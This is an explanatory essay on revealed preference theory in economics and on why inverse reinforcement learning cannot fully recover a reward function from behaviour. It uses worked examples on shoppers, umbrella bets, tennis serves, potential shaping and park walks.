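### Samuelson's proposal

In the 1930s economists explained purchases with the idea of utility, originally the satisfaction a person gets from a good, but nobody knew how to measure it. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to build the theory of demand on purchases alone, freeing it "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in lecture notes by the economist Alan Isaac). He replaced utility with the rule that a shopper who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another never buys the second basket when they could afford the first.

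According to Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Samuelson's rule yielded only some of the predictions about demand that economists had derived from utility. Hendrik Houthakker obtained the rest in 1950 by adding a stronger rule for chains of choices, under which someone who picks A over B and B over C should not pick C over A. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. Beck notes that a program intended to eliminate utility had thus produced tools for calculating it.

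### Three shoppers and two budgets

The modern form of the rule is the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, which *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) explains in detail. Suppose an observer knows what a shopper bought each week and at what prices. If the shopper bought basket A when they could have afforded B, the observer concludes that they like A at least as much as B. If B would have cost less than A, the observer concludes that they like A more, since they could have bought B and something extra. GARP forbids cycles in these conclusions, such as the shopper liking A at least as much as B, B at least as much as C, and C more than A.

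In an invented example, three shoppers each spend 10 dollars a week on bread and tea. In week 1, a loaf costs 2 dollars and a packet of tea costs 1 dollar. In week 2, the prices are swapped.

| Shopper | Bought in week 1 | Bought in week 2 | Cost of the week 2 basket at week 1 prices | Cost of the week 1 basket at week 2 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 loaf, 8 tea | 2 loaves, 4 tea | $8 | $17 |
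| Boris | 4 loaves, 2 tea | 2 loaves, 4 tea | $8 | $8 |
| Clara | 2 loaves, 6 tea | 6 loaves, 2 tea | $14 | $14 |

In week 1 Ada could have bought her later basket for 8 dollars, so she must prefer the one she bought. She didn't buy it again in week 2 because she couldn't afford it. Boris violates GARP. Each week he turned down the other week's basket although it was cheaper, so his purchases imply that he prefers each basket to the other. Clara satisfies GARP, but only because she could never afford the other week's basket. Her choices don't show which of the two she likes better.

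By Afriat's theorem, a shopper's purchases satisfy GARP if and only if they maximize some utility function that rises with the amount of every good. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without the requirement that more is better, a function that gives every basket the same utility would fit any purchases, because a shopper who is indifferent to everything might buy anything.

It is easy to see why a maximizer satisfies GARP: a cycle would require some basket to have more utility than itself. The surprising half of the theorem is that GARP is enough. For Clara, with *b* loaves and *t* packets of tea, one function that works is

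*U*(*b*, *t*) = the smaller of 2*b* + *t* and *b* + 2*t*

The first expression is what a basket costs at week 1 prices, and the second is what it costs at week 2 prices. Nothing she could afford in either week scores above 10, and both of her baskets score exactly 10. In Afriat's general construction, utility is likewise the smallest of a set of expressions, one for each purchase, based on what a basket costs at that purchase's prices. If the purchases satisfy GARP, some choice of multipliers and added constants gives each one at least as much utility as anything else the buyer could afford at the time, and a computer can find them easily.

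Usually more than one utility function fits the same purchases. If we add 2 to the second expression, Clara's purchases are still the best she could afford, but her week 1 basket now scores 10 and her week 2 basket 12. If we add 2 to the first expression instead, the scores are 12 and 10. So three functions fit all her purchases, and they disagree about which week she did better in. More purchases at other prices would probably settle that. But no finite list of purchases at fixed prices can show whether utility is concave, meaning that a blend of two baskets is worth at least as much as the corresponding average of their utilities. The theorem implies that whenever any increasing function fits, a concave one does too.

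Real shoppers often violate GARP slightly, so Afriat later proposed a way to measure the size of a violation. Boris could have bought the other week's basket for 80% of what he spent, so his score is 0.8, where 1 is perfectly consistent. The score doesn't explain why he was inconsistent, since he may have been careless or may have had a guest in week 1 who ate toast.

### What a utility function leaves out

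Clara's function doesn't include her reason for buying tea. She may drink it herself or take it to a sick neighbor. If both reasons would lead her to buy the same baskets at every price, the same functions describe her either way.

This is also true of generosity. In an experiment published in 2002, James Andreoni and John Miller asked people to divide tokens between themselves and another person. They varied how much a token was worth to each person, so giving was cheap in some rounds and expensive in others. Nearly everyone's choices satisfied GARP or came very close. An observer can therefore describe a generous person's choices with a utility function over both people's payoffs. Someone who cares about the other person, someone who would feel guilty about keeping everything, and someone who thinks fairness requires sharing could all have the same function.

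Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that revealed preferences are useful to economists because economists can ignore the reasons behind them, but that an AI system trying to learn human values must consider those reasons. One of Sotala's examples comes from American law, which once held that landowners controlled the air above their land to an indefinite height. After airplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision, noting that otherwise every transcontinental flight would expose the operator to countless trespass suits. To judge whether landowners lost much, one has to know why they wanted control of the air, not just that they preferred more control to less.

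None of this matters to a grocer who only wants to know how much tea to order. To get from someone's choices to what they value, however, an observer needs several premises that GARP doesn't supply:

- The person chooses what they want, not what they feel obliged to choose.
- The person sees the options as the observer describes them.
- The observer knows what the person believes about the options.
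- The person isn't making a mistake.

Critics of revealed preference have attacked all four.

### Sympathy, commitment and the last apple

The economist Amartya Sen argued that people sometimes choose against their own ranking of the outcomes. He illustrated this with the prisoner's dilemma in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). Each of two prisoners would get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other did, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. If they stay silent because they think betrayal is wrong, an observer who equates choice with preference will conclude that each prefers the outcome of silence, perhaps out of concern for the other's sentence. But each may rank the outcomes only by their own sentence and stay silent to follow a moral rule.

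In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen named two motives that an observer who sees only choices would confuse. Sympathy is concern for others that affects one's own welfare. If you try to stop someone's torture because knowing about it makes you feel sick, you act from sympathy. Commitment is a willingness to act even when one's own welfare isn't at stake, or would suffer. You may feel no worse for knowing about the torture but try to stop it because you think it is wrong.

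Sen illustrated the difference between sympathy and commitment with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy protests that he would have taken the small one, the second replies that his friend has nothing to complain about, since he got it. Sen thought this a good reply if the first boy would have acted from sympathy, because then he would have been glad to see his friend with the large apple. His anger suggests that he would have acted from commitment, taking the small apple out of good manners and expecting good manners in return. Either motive would have led him to choose the small apple, so only his reaction to someone else's choice gives a clue to which one he had.

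Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) gives a later example, which concerns how the options are described. A dinner guest sees one apple left in the fruit basket and politely takes nothing, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. No fixed ranking of "an apple" and "nothing" fits both choices.

A defender can answer that the options weren't the same. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking an apple and leaving another, and a ranking of these more detailed options fits the guest's choices. This seems right, but observers can choose that description only if they already have some idea that the guest cares about manners. The number of apples matters to the guest, and the color of the tablecloth presumably doesn't. If observers could include any detail in the description, every option on every menu would be unique, so no choice could be inconsistent with another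 and GARP would rule out nothing.

### Beliefs and desires can trade off

Ben's can of anchovies illustrated that what people choose depends on their beliefs as well as their preferences. The philosopher Daniel Hausman builds his objection on this problem. As Beck presents the argument, choices therefore can't be the same as preferences, and an observer can't infer one from the other without information about beliefs. Beck's example is Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, concludes that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. He thinks they took a reasonable demand for testable theories too far by banning mention of mental states.

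Models of consumer choice usually avoid the problem by assuming that buyers know everything relevant about the goods. This assumption is fairly accurate for bread but much less so for insurance, because the insurance people buy depends on how likely they think a fire or an illness is.

Indifference between two bets can fit almost any belief about the odds, provided the values differ to match. Suppose an umbrella seller is indifferent between receiving a dollar if it rains tomorrow and receiving a dollar if it stays dry. The seller may think rain has a probability of 0.5 and value the dollar equally either way. Or the seller may think rain has a probability of 0.8 and value a dollar four times as much on a dry day, when nobody buys umbrellas and money is short. The expected value is then 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the rainy-day dollar and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for the dry-day dollar. In general, if the probability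 of rain is *p*, the seller is indifferent when a dollar is worth *p*/(1 − *p*) times as much on a dry day as on a rainy one.

Offering the seller more bets doesn't distinguish the two explanations. If a bet pays *r* dollars when it rains and *d* dollars when it doesn't, and the amounts are small enough that each further dollar is worth the same as the last, its value is 0.5*r* + 0.5*d* under the first explanation and 0.8*r* + 0.8*d* under the second. The second value is always 1.6 times the first, so the ranking of all such bets is the same under both. The explanations lead to different predictions only if the seller's beliefs change. If a trusted forecast put the chance of rain at 0.5, a seller who valued the dollars equally would be indifferent between a rainy-day dollar and a dry-day dollar, while one who valued dry-day dollars more would choose the dry-day dollar.

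The usual solution, which goes back to Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), is to assume that a prize is worth the same whatever happens, so that we can infer people's beliefs from their bets. The assumption is harmless for a coin toss but doubtful when an umbrella seller bets on rain, because the prize may be worth more to the seller in dry weather, when sales are low. We can't tell from the seller's bets whether the assumption holds.

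In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), Charles Manski proposed a more direct remedy, asking people how likely they think events are. To infer preferences, economists had tended to assume what people expect, usually that their expectations are correct. Manski reviewed surveys that asked people for the percent chance of events in their own lives, such as losing a job, and found that most respondents were willing to answer and did so reasonably sensibly. He recommended combining these answers with data on choices. If the umbrella seller reports an 80% chance of rain, we can calculate that a dry-day dollar is worth four times as much to them.

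When asked how likely something is, people round their answers, and some say "50 percent" when they mean that they have no idea. But they are less tempted to flatter themselves when estimating the chance of rain than when explaining why they give to charity, so asking about beliefs may be more reliable than asking about motives.

Knowing a person's beliefs can also help identify their motives. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 10 dollars and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. A player who offers half may be fair-minded, but a selfish player might also offer half if they thought an offer of 2 dollars had only a 50% chance of acceptance. Keeping 8 dollars half the time is worth 4 dollars on average, while an even split that is sure to be accepted is worth 5. If the player honestly reports being sure that the other would accept 2 dollars, selfishness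 no longer explains the offer.

### Inferring beliefs from a known goal

If an observer knows what a person wants, the person's choices can also be evidence about their beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of methods for inferring preferences from repeated choices, gives the example of professional tennis players. An observer can reasonably assume that a server wants to win the game, and so assign 1 to winning and 0 to losing in a model. The observer doesn't know how the server thinks the direction of each serve affects the chance of winning, but the directions the server chooses are evidence about those beliefs. Rawat and Rust add that inferring the beliefs also requires some assumptions about the form they can have.

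The example is based on *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024), which uses records of whether servers aimed to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. Its model distinguishes 324 situations by the score and the directions of recent serves. Describing play in each situation separately would have taken 4,536 parameters for every pair of players, so the paper assumes simpler patterns that take only 44.

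If players mixed their serves ideally, all three directions would give them the same chance of winning the game, since otherwise they could gain by using the best direction more often. The chances differed for most of the elite players Anderson and colleagues studied. By their estimates, the best choice of directions would have raised Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%, assuming Djokovic didn't notice and adapt. Anderson and colleagues conclude that servers lose these chances mainly because they misjudge their own and their opponents' strengths, not because they act poorly on their beliefs.

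But the observer has to get the goal exactly right, even in tennis. Anderson and colleagues compared a model in which the server tries to win the whole game with one in which the server tries to win only the current point. The first model could explain the serves only if players were too pessimistic about how their serves would turn out, and the researchers nearly always rejected it. The second usually fitted best. Both goals are natural for a tennis player, but they lead to different conclusions about what the same player believes.

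Researchers also dispute how much error there is to explain. *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) examined nearly half a million serves from more than 3,000 matches and found that men's win rates were very close to the ideal. Anderson and colleagues think earlier tests missed the errors because they treated each point as a separate contest. Small errors on single points add up over a game. If a server wins 55% of points instead of 50%, their share of games won rises from 50% to about 62%.

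### From choice to welfare

Economists also use revealed preference to judge whether a policy makes people better off. They reason that if someone chooses A over B, a policy that gives that person A is better for them than one that gives them B. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), Kőszegi and Rabin give two reasons why choices can't support this conclusion without further assumptions.

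The first applies even to people who never make mistakes. How well off someone is may depend on which options they had as well as on what they got. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a person who always shares when given the chance. The person may enjoy sharing and be glad of the opportunity, or may share only to avoid guilt and wish nobody had asked. The following invented numbers describe two such people.

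| Situation | Someone who enjoys sharing | Someone who shares from guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Has the chance to share and does | 10 | 6 |
| Has the chance to share and doesn't | 5 | 3 |
| Never has the chance | 8 | 8 |

Both people share every time, but a charity collector who rings the bell makes the first person better off by 2 and the second worse off by 2.

One might try to tell the motives apart by letting people choose whether to be asked. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer used this idea in 2001 to study temptation. Someone who would eat candy if it were available, but chooses in advance to have only an apple, reveals that the candy is a temptation. Kőszegi and Rabin answer that the method can fail. A person might be happier without candy in the house but never get rid of it, because that would mean admitting weakness. Similarly, the guilty sharer might feel even guiltier about hiding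 from the collector. The choices of both would then look the same as those of people who are happy to have the option.

*Welfare and the Act of Choosing* argues that when people feel guilt, pride or anxiety about choosing, an outcome they choose for themselves isn't equivalent to the same outcome when a government chooses it for them. Evidence from people's own choices may therefore not show how good an outcome would be if a government chose it for them.

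Kőszegi and Rabin's other reason is that people make mistakes. Among other evidence, they cite a 2002 study by Louis Giordano and colleagues in which long-time heroin addicts put a price on a future dose of buprenorphine, a heroin substitute. Addicts who were satiated at the time offered significantly less than those who were deprived, although both groups were pricing the same dose at the same future time. If experienced addicts misjudge their future cravings, a sixteen-year-old who starts smoking may well do so too, and the decision to start is poor evidence that smoking is good for them.

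Sotala gives a simpler case. In a test of self-control, children point at either a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing they will get the tray they *don't* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five. An observer who took these choices at face value would conclude that the children prefer two treats to five.

Kőszegi and Rabin think choices can reveal preferences and mistakes together, provided the observer starts from a case where the preference is obvious. Suppose someone has just seen a fair coin land heads three times. They can choose a bet that pays 120 dollars for heads and 90 for tails, worth 105 dollars on average, or one that pays 85 for heads and 120 for tails, worth 102.50. They pick the second. After three tails they make the mirror-image choice, and with no previous tosses they take the more valuable bet.

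If money is worth the same to them whichever way the coin lands, as it presumably is, and they want the larger average payment, the choice makes sense only if they put the chance of another heads below about 0.46. They seem to believe the gambler's fallacy, that tails is "due" after a run of heads. An observer who knows this can interpret a less obvious choice. After three heads, the same person turns down an offer of 5 oranges for heads and 5 apples for tails, and takes one of 4 apples for heads and 4 oranges for tails. Since they expect tails, they must like oranges better than apples, even though their mistake leads them to accept less fruit.

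The person might instead understand coins perfectly and just enjoy betting on a change. Kőszegi and Rabin admit that an observer can always invent a preference that makes a mistake look rational. They favor the gambler's fallacy because it also predicts what the person will do with coins, fruit and anything else that depends on chance, while the invented preference has to be adjusted for each new case. That is a good reason to prefer it, but it relies on ideas about psychology as well as the person's choices. The same problem is more serious in AI research when an observer has to infer someone's goals and errors at once.

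### What the defenders defend

Economists use the word "preference" when they predict choices, explain them and judge what is good for people. The main defenses of revealed preference apply to different uses of the word.

In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), Gul and Pesendorfer argue that economics and psychology address different questions, and that the content of an economic theory is what it implies about choices. If a theory inspired by brain scans or questionnaires makes new predictions about behavior, economists can test them; otherwise, the added psychology makes no difference to economics.

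This argument is strong for forecasting how much tea people will buy after a tax. It is weak when two theories predict the same choices but have different implications for welfare, as with the two people who share. Gul and Pesendorfer would reply that economists use "welfare" to mean only what people would choose, so economics has nothing further to settle. They can define the word that way, but then "this policy increases welfare" means much less than it seems to. An observer who wants to know someone's values still needs to answer the question Gul and Pesendorfer set aside.

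The philosopher Johanna Thoma defends revealed preference theory but accepts part of Hausman's objection (*In defence of revealed preference theory*, 2020). She agrees that economists must refer to some of a person's mental states to describe the options that person is choosing between. Sam, for example, was choosing what seemed to be avocado cream. Once the options are described this way, Thoma argues, economists can still treat a preference as a pattern in what the person chooses and keep their usual methods.

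Thoma's argument allows economists to keep treating preference as a summary of behavior. It also applies to the dinner guest, whose options have to include "taking the last apple". But economists have to learn about the person's mental states from something other than the choice itself. In the weather bet, they would still need to find out whether the umbrella seller expects rain.

Beck is not persuaded that economists need this view. Thoma holds that the view keeps economics separate from psychology, avoids dependence on doubtful psychological theories and applies to people who make decisions in very different ways. Beck replies that economists could have these advantages and still treat preferences as mental states, if they defined a preference by its role in producing choices and left open how the brain performs that role. They could then also use evidence other than choices, such as what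 people say.

Beck's alternative also has an advantage in explaining choices. If a preference for vegetarian food is just a pattern of choosing it, then explaining a vegetarian order by that preference amounts to saying that the diner chose the dish because the diner chose it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, rejects the view of explanation behind this objection. On her account, a theory can explain by unifying many different facts under a few general patterns, without identifying what caused each of them. This may be a good account of what an economist does when one utility function covers thousands of purchases, but it can't justify a claim about motives, because a motive is by definition what moved the person to act.

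*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) defends the use of choices to judge welfare, without assuming that people are consistent. In this approach, option A counts as better for a person than option B only if the person never chooses B when both are available. Suppose an employee can save 0%, 3% or 6% of their salary for retirement. They keep 3% when the form comes with 3% filled in and 6% when it comes with 6% filled in, but they never choose 0%, whatever is filled in. Bernheim and Rangel would conclude that 3% and 6% are both better for this employee than 0%, but would not rank 3% against 6%.

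Bernheim and Rangel defer to people's choices and acknowledge when those choices conflict. They also let economists disregard a choice if there is evidence of a mistake, for instance that the employee misread the form. Such evidence often comes from psychology, so they allow economists to use a wider range of evidence than Gul and Pesendorfer do.

Their method can't separate motives that always lead to the same choice. If a householder gives 20 dollars every time a collector calls, giving counts as better for them than refusing, whether they give gladly or from embarrassment. That conclusion may be sound for someone who has already opened the door, but it doesn't show whether they would want the charity to send more collectors.

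## Reward functions that rational behavior cannot tell apart

An observer who uses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can't recover an agent's reward function from behavior alone, even if the agent is rational and has correct beliefs, and the observer knows how the environment works and can watch for as long as they like. The problem therefore remains even without the false beliefs, mistakes and feelings about choosing that critics of revealed preference point to. Researchers have worked out exactly which reward functions remain consistent with the observed behavior.

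### Ng and Russell's condition

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gives a condition that describes all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The simplest version covers a finite number of states and a reward that depends only on the state.

The value of a state is the reward there plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next. Write *R* for the list of rewards, *V* for the list of values, *P* for the table of transition probabilities under the observed policy, and γ for the discount factor. Then *V* = *R* + γ*PV*, which gives *V* = (*I* − γ*P*)⁻¹*R*, where *I* is the identity matrix. The observed policy is best if no other action leads to more valuable states on average, as Oh shows in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If *P*ₐ is the table of transition probabilities for taking action *a* instead, the condition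 is

(*P* − *P*ₐ)(*I* − γ*P*)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0 in every state, for every action *a*

For example, suppose someone decides each period whether to spend the next one at home or in the park, and always chooses the park. A period at home gives a reward of *x*, a period in the park gives *y*, and the discount factor is 0.9. Staying in the park forever is worth 10*y*, while starting at home and then staying in the park forever is worth *x* + 9*y*. Starting in the park is therefore worth *y* − *x* more, and the condition becomes *y* ≥ *x*.

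If the reward is 0 at home and 1 at the park, the person goes because they enjoy the park. If it is −1 at home and 0 at the park, they go to get away from home. The observer sees the same walks either way. Mixtures of motives also fit, because adding any two reward functions that satisfy the condition gives another that satisfies it.

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the condition for any policy, just as a utility function that is the same for every basket fits any purchases. We could require the observed policy to be the only best one, which would rule out the zero reward. But as the blog post *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains, rewards arbitrarily close to zero would still fit. In the example, the reward for the park could be only a millionth higher than the reward for home.

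### Moving reward between moments

Potential shaping produces less trivial alternatives. Choose any function *h* that gives a number to each state, called its potential, and define a new reward

*r′*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γE[*h*(*s′*)] − *h*(*s*)

where *s′* is the next state and E stands for the average over the states that might come next. The agent in effect pays *h*(*s*) for leaving a state and collects the discounted potential of the state it reaches.

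Along any sequence of states, most of the extra terms cancel. In the first period they are γ*h*(*s*₁) − *h*(*s*₀). In the second they are γ*h*(*s*₂) − *h*(*s*₁), which the agent discounts by γ, so γ*h*(*s*₁) cancels. The same happens in every later period. After *n* periods only γⁿ*h*(*s*ₙ) − *h*(*s*₀) remains, and γⁿ*h*(*s*ₙ) shrinks to zero as *n* grows. Shaping therefore changes the total value of every plan that starts from *s*₀ by the same amount, −*h*(*s*₀), so the best policy does not change.

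Suppose the reward is −1 for walking to the park, 1 for each period spent there, and 0 for everything else. Suppose also that *h*(home) = 0 and *h*(park) = 10.

| State and action | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home, stay | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| At home, set out | −1 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 8 |
| In the park, stay | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | 0 |
| In the park, leave | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −10 |

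Going to the park and staying there is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 under the original reward. It is also worth 8 under the shaped reward, but all of that comes from setting out. Under both rewards, staying at home forever is worth 0, and a person already in the park loses 2.8 by going home and coming straight back instead of staying. A rational person would therefore go to the park and stay there under either reward. But the original reward describes someone who puts up with the walk because they enjoy the park, while the shaped reward describes someone who loves setting out, gets nothing from being in the park and hates to leave.

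If the path is closed and setting out leads nowhere, the two people behave differently. The person with the original reward stays at home because they would lose 1 for each useless attempt. The person with the shaped reward gets 8 for each attempt, so they keep setting out forever.

This is consistent with a theorem that Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in 1999, by which potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, the theorem concerns rewards that depend on the next state as well as the action. If we recalculated the shaping term for the closed path, it would be 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, and the reward for setting out would be −1 again. The observer can't make this correction because they have only seen setting out lead to the park and can't tell how much of the 8 was for arriving.

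### What an unpredictable agent reveals

An agent that always takes the best action reveals only which action is best in each state. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways to assign an action to every state, so learning which one the agent follows provides at most about 16 bits of information. The reward function consists of 30 numbers, one for each pair of state and action, and each could take any value.

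An agent that sometimes takes other actions reveals more, because the observer can also see how often it takes them. In each state the probabilities of the 3 actions add up to 1, so two of them determine the third, and a random policy has 20 free numbers across the 10 states. The reward function has 30 numbers, so 10 remain undetermined, one for each state, just as a potential *h* has one value for each state.

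Cao and colleagues prove that the match is no coincidence. Their agent maximizes its reward plus a bonus for unpredictability, equal to a constant λ times the entropy of its choices. It then takes action *a* in state *s* with probability

π(*a* | *s*) = exp((*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)) / λ)

where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards, and *V*(*s*) is the value of being in the state. Like a Boltzmann-rational agent, this one chooses better actions more often, though its values include the future bonuses.

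Since *Q* is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, taking logarithms gives λ log π(*a* | *s*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γE[*V*(*s′*)] − *V*(*s*). Writing *h* for −*V* and rearranging gives

*r*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a* | *s*) + γE[*h*(*s′*)] − *h*(*s*)

The observer knows the policy but not the values. Cao and colleagues show that every choice of *h* gives a reward function that produces the observed policy, and that no other reward functions do.

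When λ is known, behavior does determine how much better one action is than another. If λ = 1 and someone at home sets out 90% of the time, setting out must be better than staying by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, counting everything that follows from each choice. The observer can't tell how much of the 2.2 comes from the walk and how much from the park. They need to know λ because doubling both λ and every reward leaves the policy unchanged.

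The simplest choice is *h* = 0, which makes the reward equal to λ times the log of the observed choice probability. This reward fits any policy that gives every action a positive probability. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it a myopic reward because every state then has a value of zero, so the agent has no reason to plan ahead.

Suppose the person sets out from home 90% of the time and, once in the park, stays 95% of the time. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, all four reward functions below produce that behavior.

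| Reward function | Set out | Stay at home | Stay in the park | Leave the park | Chance of setting out if the path is closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log of the choice probability | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.05 | −3.00 | 90% |
| Actions that lead home pay 0 | 1.57 | 0 | 2.32 | 0 | 83% |
| Actions that lead to the park pay 0 | 0 | −2.25 | 0 | −2.99 | 90% |
| Setting out costs 1, staying at home pays 0 | −1 | 0 | 2.61 | 2.86 | 27% |

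The log-probability reward is higher for setting out than for staying at home because the person sets out more often. This amounts to saying that people want to do what they do. It also implies that someone who walks to the park 90% of the time would keep setting out 90% of the time after the path had closed. The last row describes someone who dislikes the walk but likes the park. That seems a much more natural motive, but the observed behavior fits the other rewards equally well.

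Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that searching over log-probability rewards is equivalent to fitting a policy directly to the data, so a program that did this would just be imitating the person. They also extend the result of Cao and colleagues from finite lists of states and actions to continuous ones, such as the positions and movements of a robot arm. In their setting, which has a fixed number of periods, two rewards produce the same behavior only if they differ by potential shaping and by changes to the rewards for things that practically never happen.

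Their main result is that, for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, the squared error in the weights falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. But their measure of error excludes differences that don't affect behavior. Doubling the number of demonstrations would therefore roughly halve the error in what behavior can reveal, but the observer would still learn nothing about the potential.

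### The same result in economics

Economists reached this conclusion earlier, in models of dynamic discrete choice. These describe people who repeatedly choose among a few options, such as replacing a bus engine this month or keeping it running. Rawat and Rust point out that a rational agent in such a model would normally have one best action in each state, which seems to conflict with the variation in real choices. Economists explain the variation by assuming that the agent sees things the observer doesn't, such as a mechanic noticing an odd noise.

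*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that two models of an agent predict the same observable behavior when their scales match. In one, the agent gets a bonus for being unpredictable. In the other, the agent always picks what suits it best, but what suits it best depends partly on influences that observers can't see, which follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. For example, two people may both go to the park on most days. One skips some days because they like variety, and the other because something else suits them better on those days, for reasons nobody else can see.

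Kang credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with proving in 2002 that choices in these models identify rewards only up to a potential. They also showed that fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in each state in advance removes this ambiguity. The choice probabilities show how much better or worse every other action is than the anchor, and the anchor's known reward lets us solve for the value of each state. From these values, we can calculate the remaining rewards.

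In John Rust's 1987 model of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, which has a known price. A walk in the park has no such price. The table's second and third rows use different anchors. One sets the reward for going home or staying there to 0, and the other sets the reward for going to the park or staying there to 0. With the home anchor, the person seems to enjoy the park, while with the park anchor, they seem to dislike being at home.

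Kang describes the anchor as a normalization, which fixes the level of the reward without restricting the preferences that the model can represent. That is true for describing the observed behavior. But the two anchors lead to different predictions for the closed path, 83% and 90%, so predicting behavior there requires evidence that the anchor is right. Economists often want such predictions. For example, Denmark had long taxed new cars heavily with little variation, and Rawat and Rust describe how researchers estimated what car buyers wanted to predict the effects of a lower tax.

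### Assumptions about the form of the reward

Another approach assumes that the reward depends only on the state, as in Ng and Russell's condition. Suppose someone chooses the park 90% of the time, both from home and from the park itself. The reward for a period in the park must then be about 2.44 higher than for a period at home. The observer still can't tell whether the park is pleasant or home is unpleasant, because adding the same number to both rewards doesn't change the person's choices.

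The data can contradict this assumption but can't confirm it. The person in the table sets out 90% of the time but stays 95% of the time. Both actions lead to the park, so someone who cared only about places would take them equally often. No state-only reward fits this person, so something about the actions must matter to them. If the two percentages were equal, a state-only reward would fit, but so would rewards that depend on the actions.

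Even when the assumption is true, it helps only if the agent's choices connect the states in the right way. Consider a sailor who always spends one month at sea and the next ashore, and chooses only which ship and which port. We could add an amount *c* to the reward for every month at sea and subtract *c*/γ from the reward for every month ashore without changing what the sailor does. We can therefore learn from the sailor's choices which ships and ports they like, but not whether they prefer the sea to the land. Cao and colleagues show that this kind of alternation is what prevents us from identifying the reward when the environment is deterministic.

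A deadline can also help distinguish the rewards. If the person is about to move away and doesn't care where they spend the final night, their choice on the last day depends only on that day's reward for each action. The person who dislikes the walk would set out only 27% of the time, while someone with the log-probability reward would still set out 90% of the time. If the reward is the same every day, observing choices on the last two days before enough such moves determines all four rewards up to a constant. In general, Cao and colleagues require that the agent can reach every state in the same number of steps, and that its possible routes differ enough in how long the agent spends in each state. If the reward could change from day to day, all the ambiguity would return.

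### Comparing demonstrations with stated comparisons

Researchers can show people two courses of events and ask which is better, instead of watching them act. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what each kind of data leaves undetermined about the reward function, even in unlimited amounts. Their results assume a single environment. The table leaves out rewards for events that can't happen in that environment, because they can't be inferred from any data collected there.

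| Kind of data | What stays open |
|---|---|
| The policy of an agent that takes only the best actions | Any change that leaves the same actions best |
| The policy of an agent that takes better actions more often | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action |
| Noisy comparisons of complete courses of events | Potential shaping, if all starting states have the same potential |
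| Noisy comparisons of short clips | Nothing |
| Error-free comparisons of short clips | The scale of the reward, and in some environments more |

Moving reward from one outcome to another can leave a decision unchanged, as when Miriam gets a flu vaccination. Suppose her chance of flu is 10% with the vaccination and 40% without it, and that flu has a reward of −10. Her expected reward is then −1 if she gets vaccinated and −4 if she doesn't. A reward function that ignores flu and assigns −1 to being vaccinated and −4 to not being vaccinated leads to the same decision. If a new strain made her chance of flu 40% either way, someone who cared only about avoiding flu would have no reason to get vaccinated, but someone who liked being vaccinated would still do it.

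Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the outcome probabilities of some actions change, an observer can choose any average rewards for those actions under the new probabilities, and some reward function will match both those averages and everything the agent did before. The result applies when rewards can depend on outcomes as well as on states and actions.

Asking a person to compare complete courses of events doesn't solve the problem of potential shaping. With either of the two rewards in the first park example, walking to the park and staying forever is worth 8, while walking there, turning around and staying at home is worth −1. Every other complete plan that starts at home also has the same value with both rewards, so the person would give the same answers whichever reward they had.

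Short clips do distinguish the rewards. Suppose two clips each show a single period, one of setting out and the other of staying at home. With the original reward, they are worth −1 and 0, so the person prefers the clip of staying at home. With the shaped reward, they are worth 8 and 0, so the person prefers the other clip. This works only if people judge a clip by what happens in it. Someone who dislikes walking might still choose the clip of setting out because it leads to the park, and their answer would then mix present and future rewards just as their behavior does.

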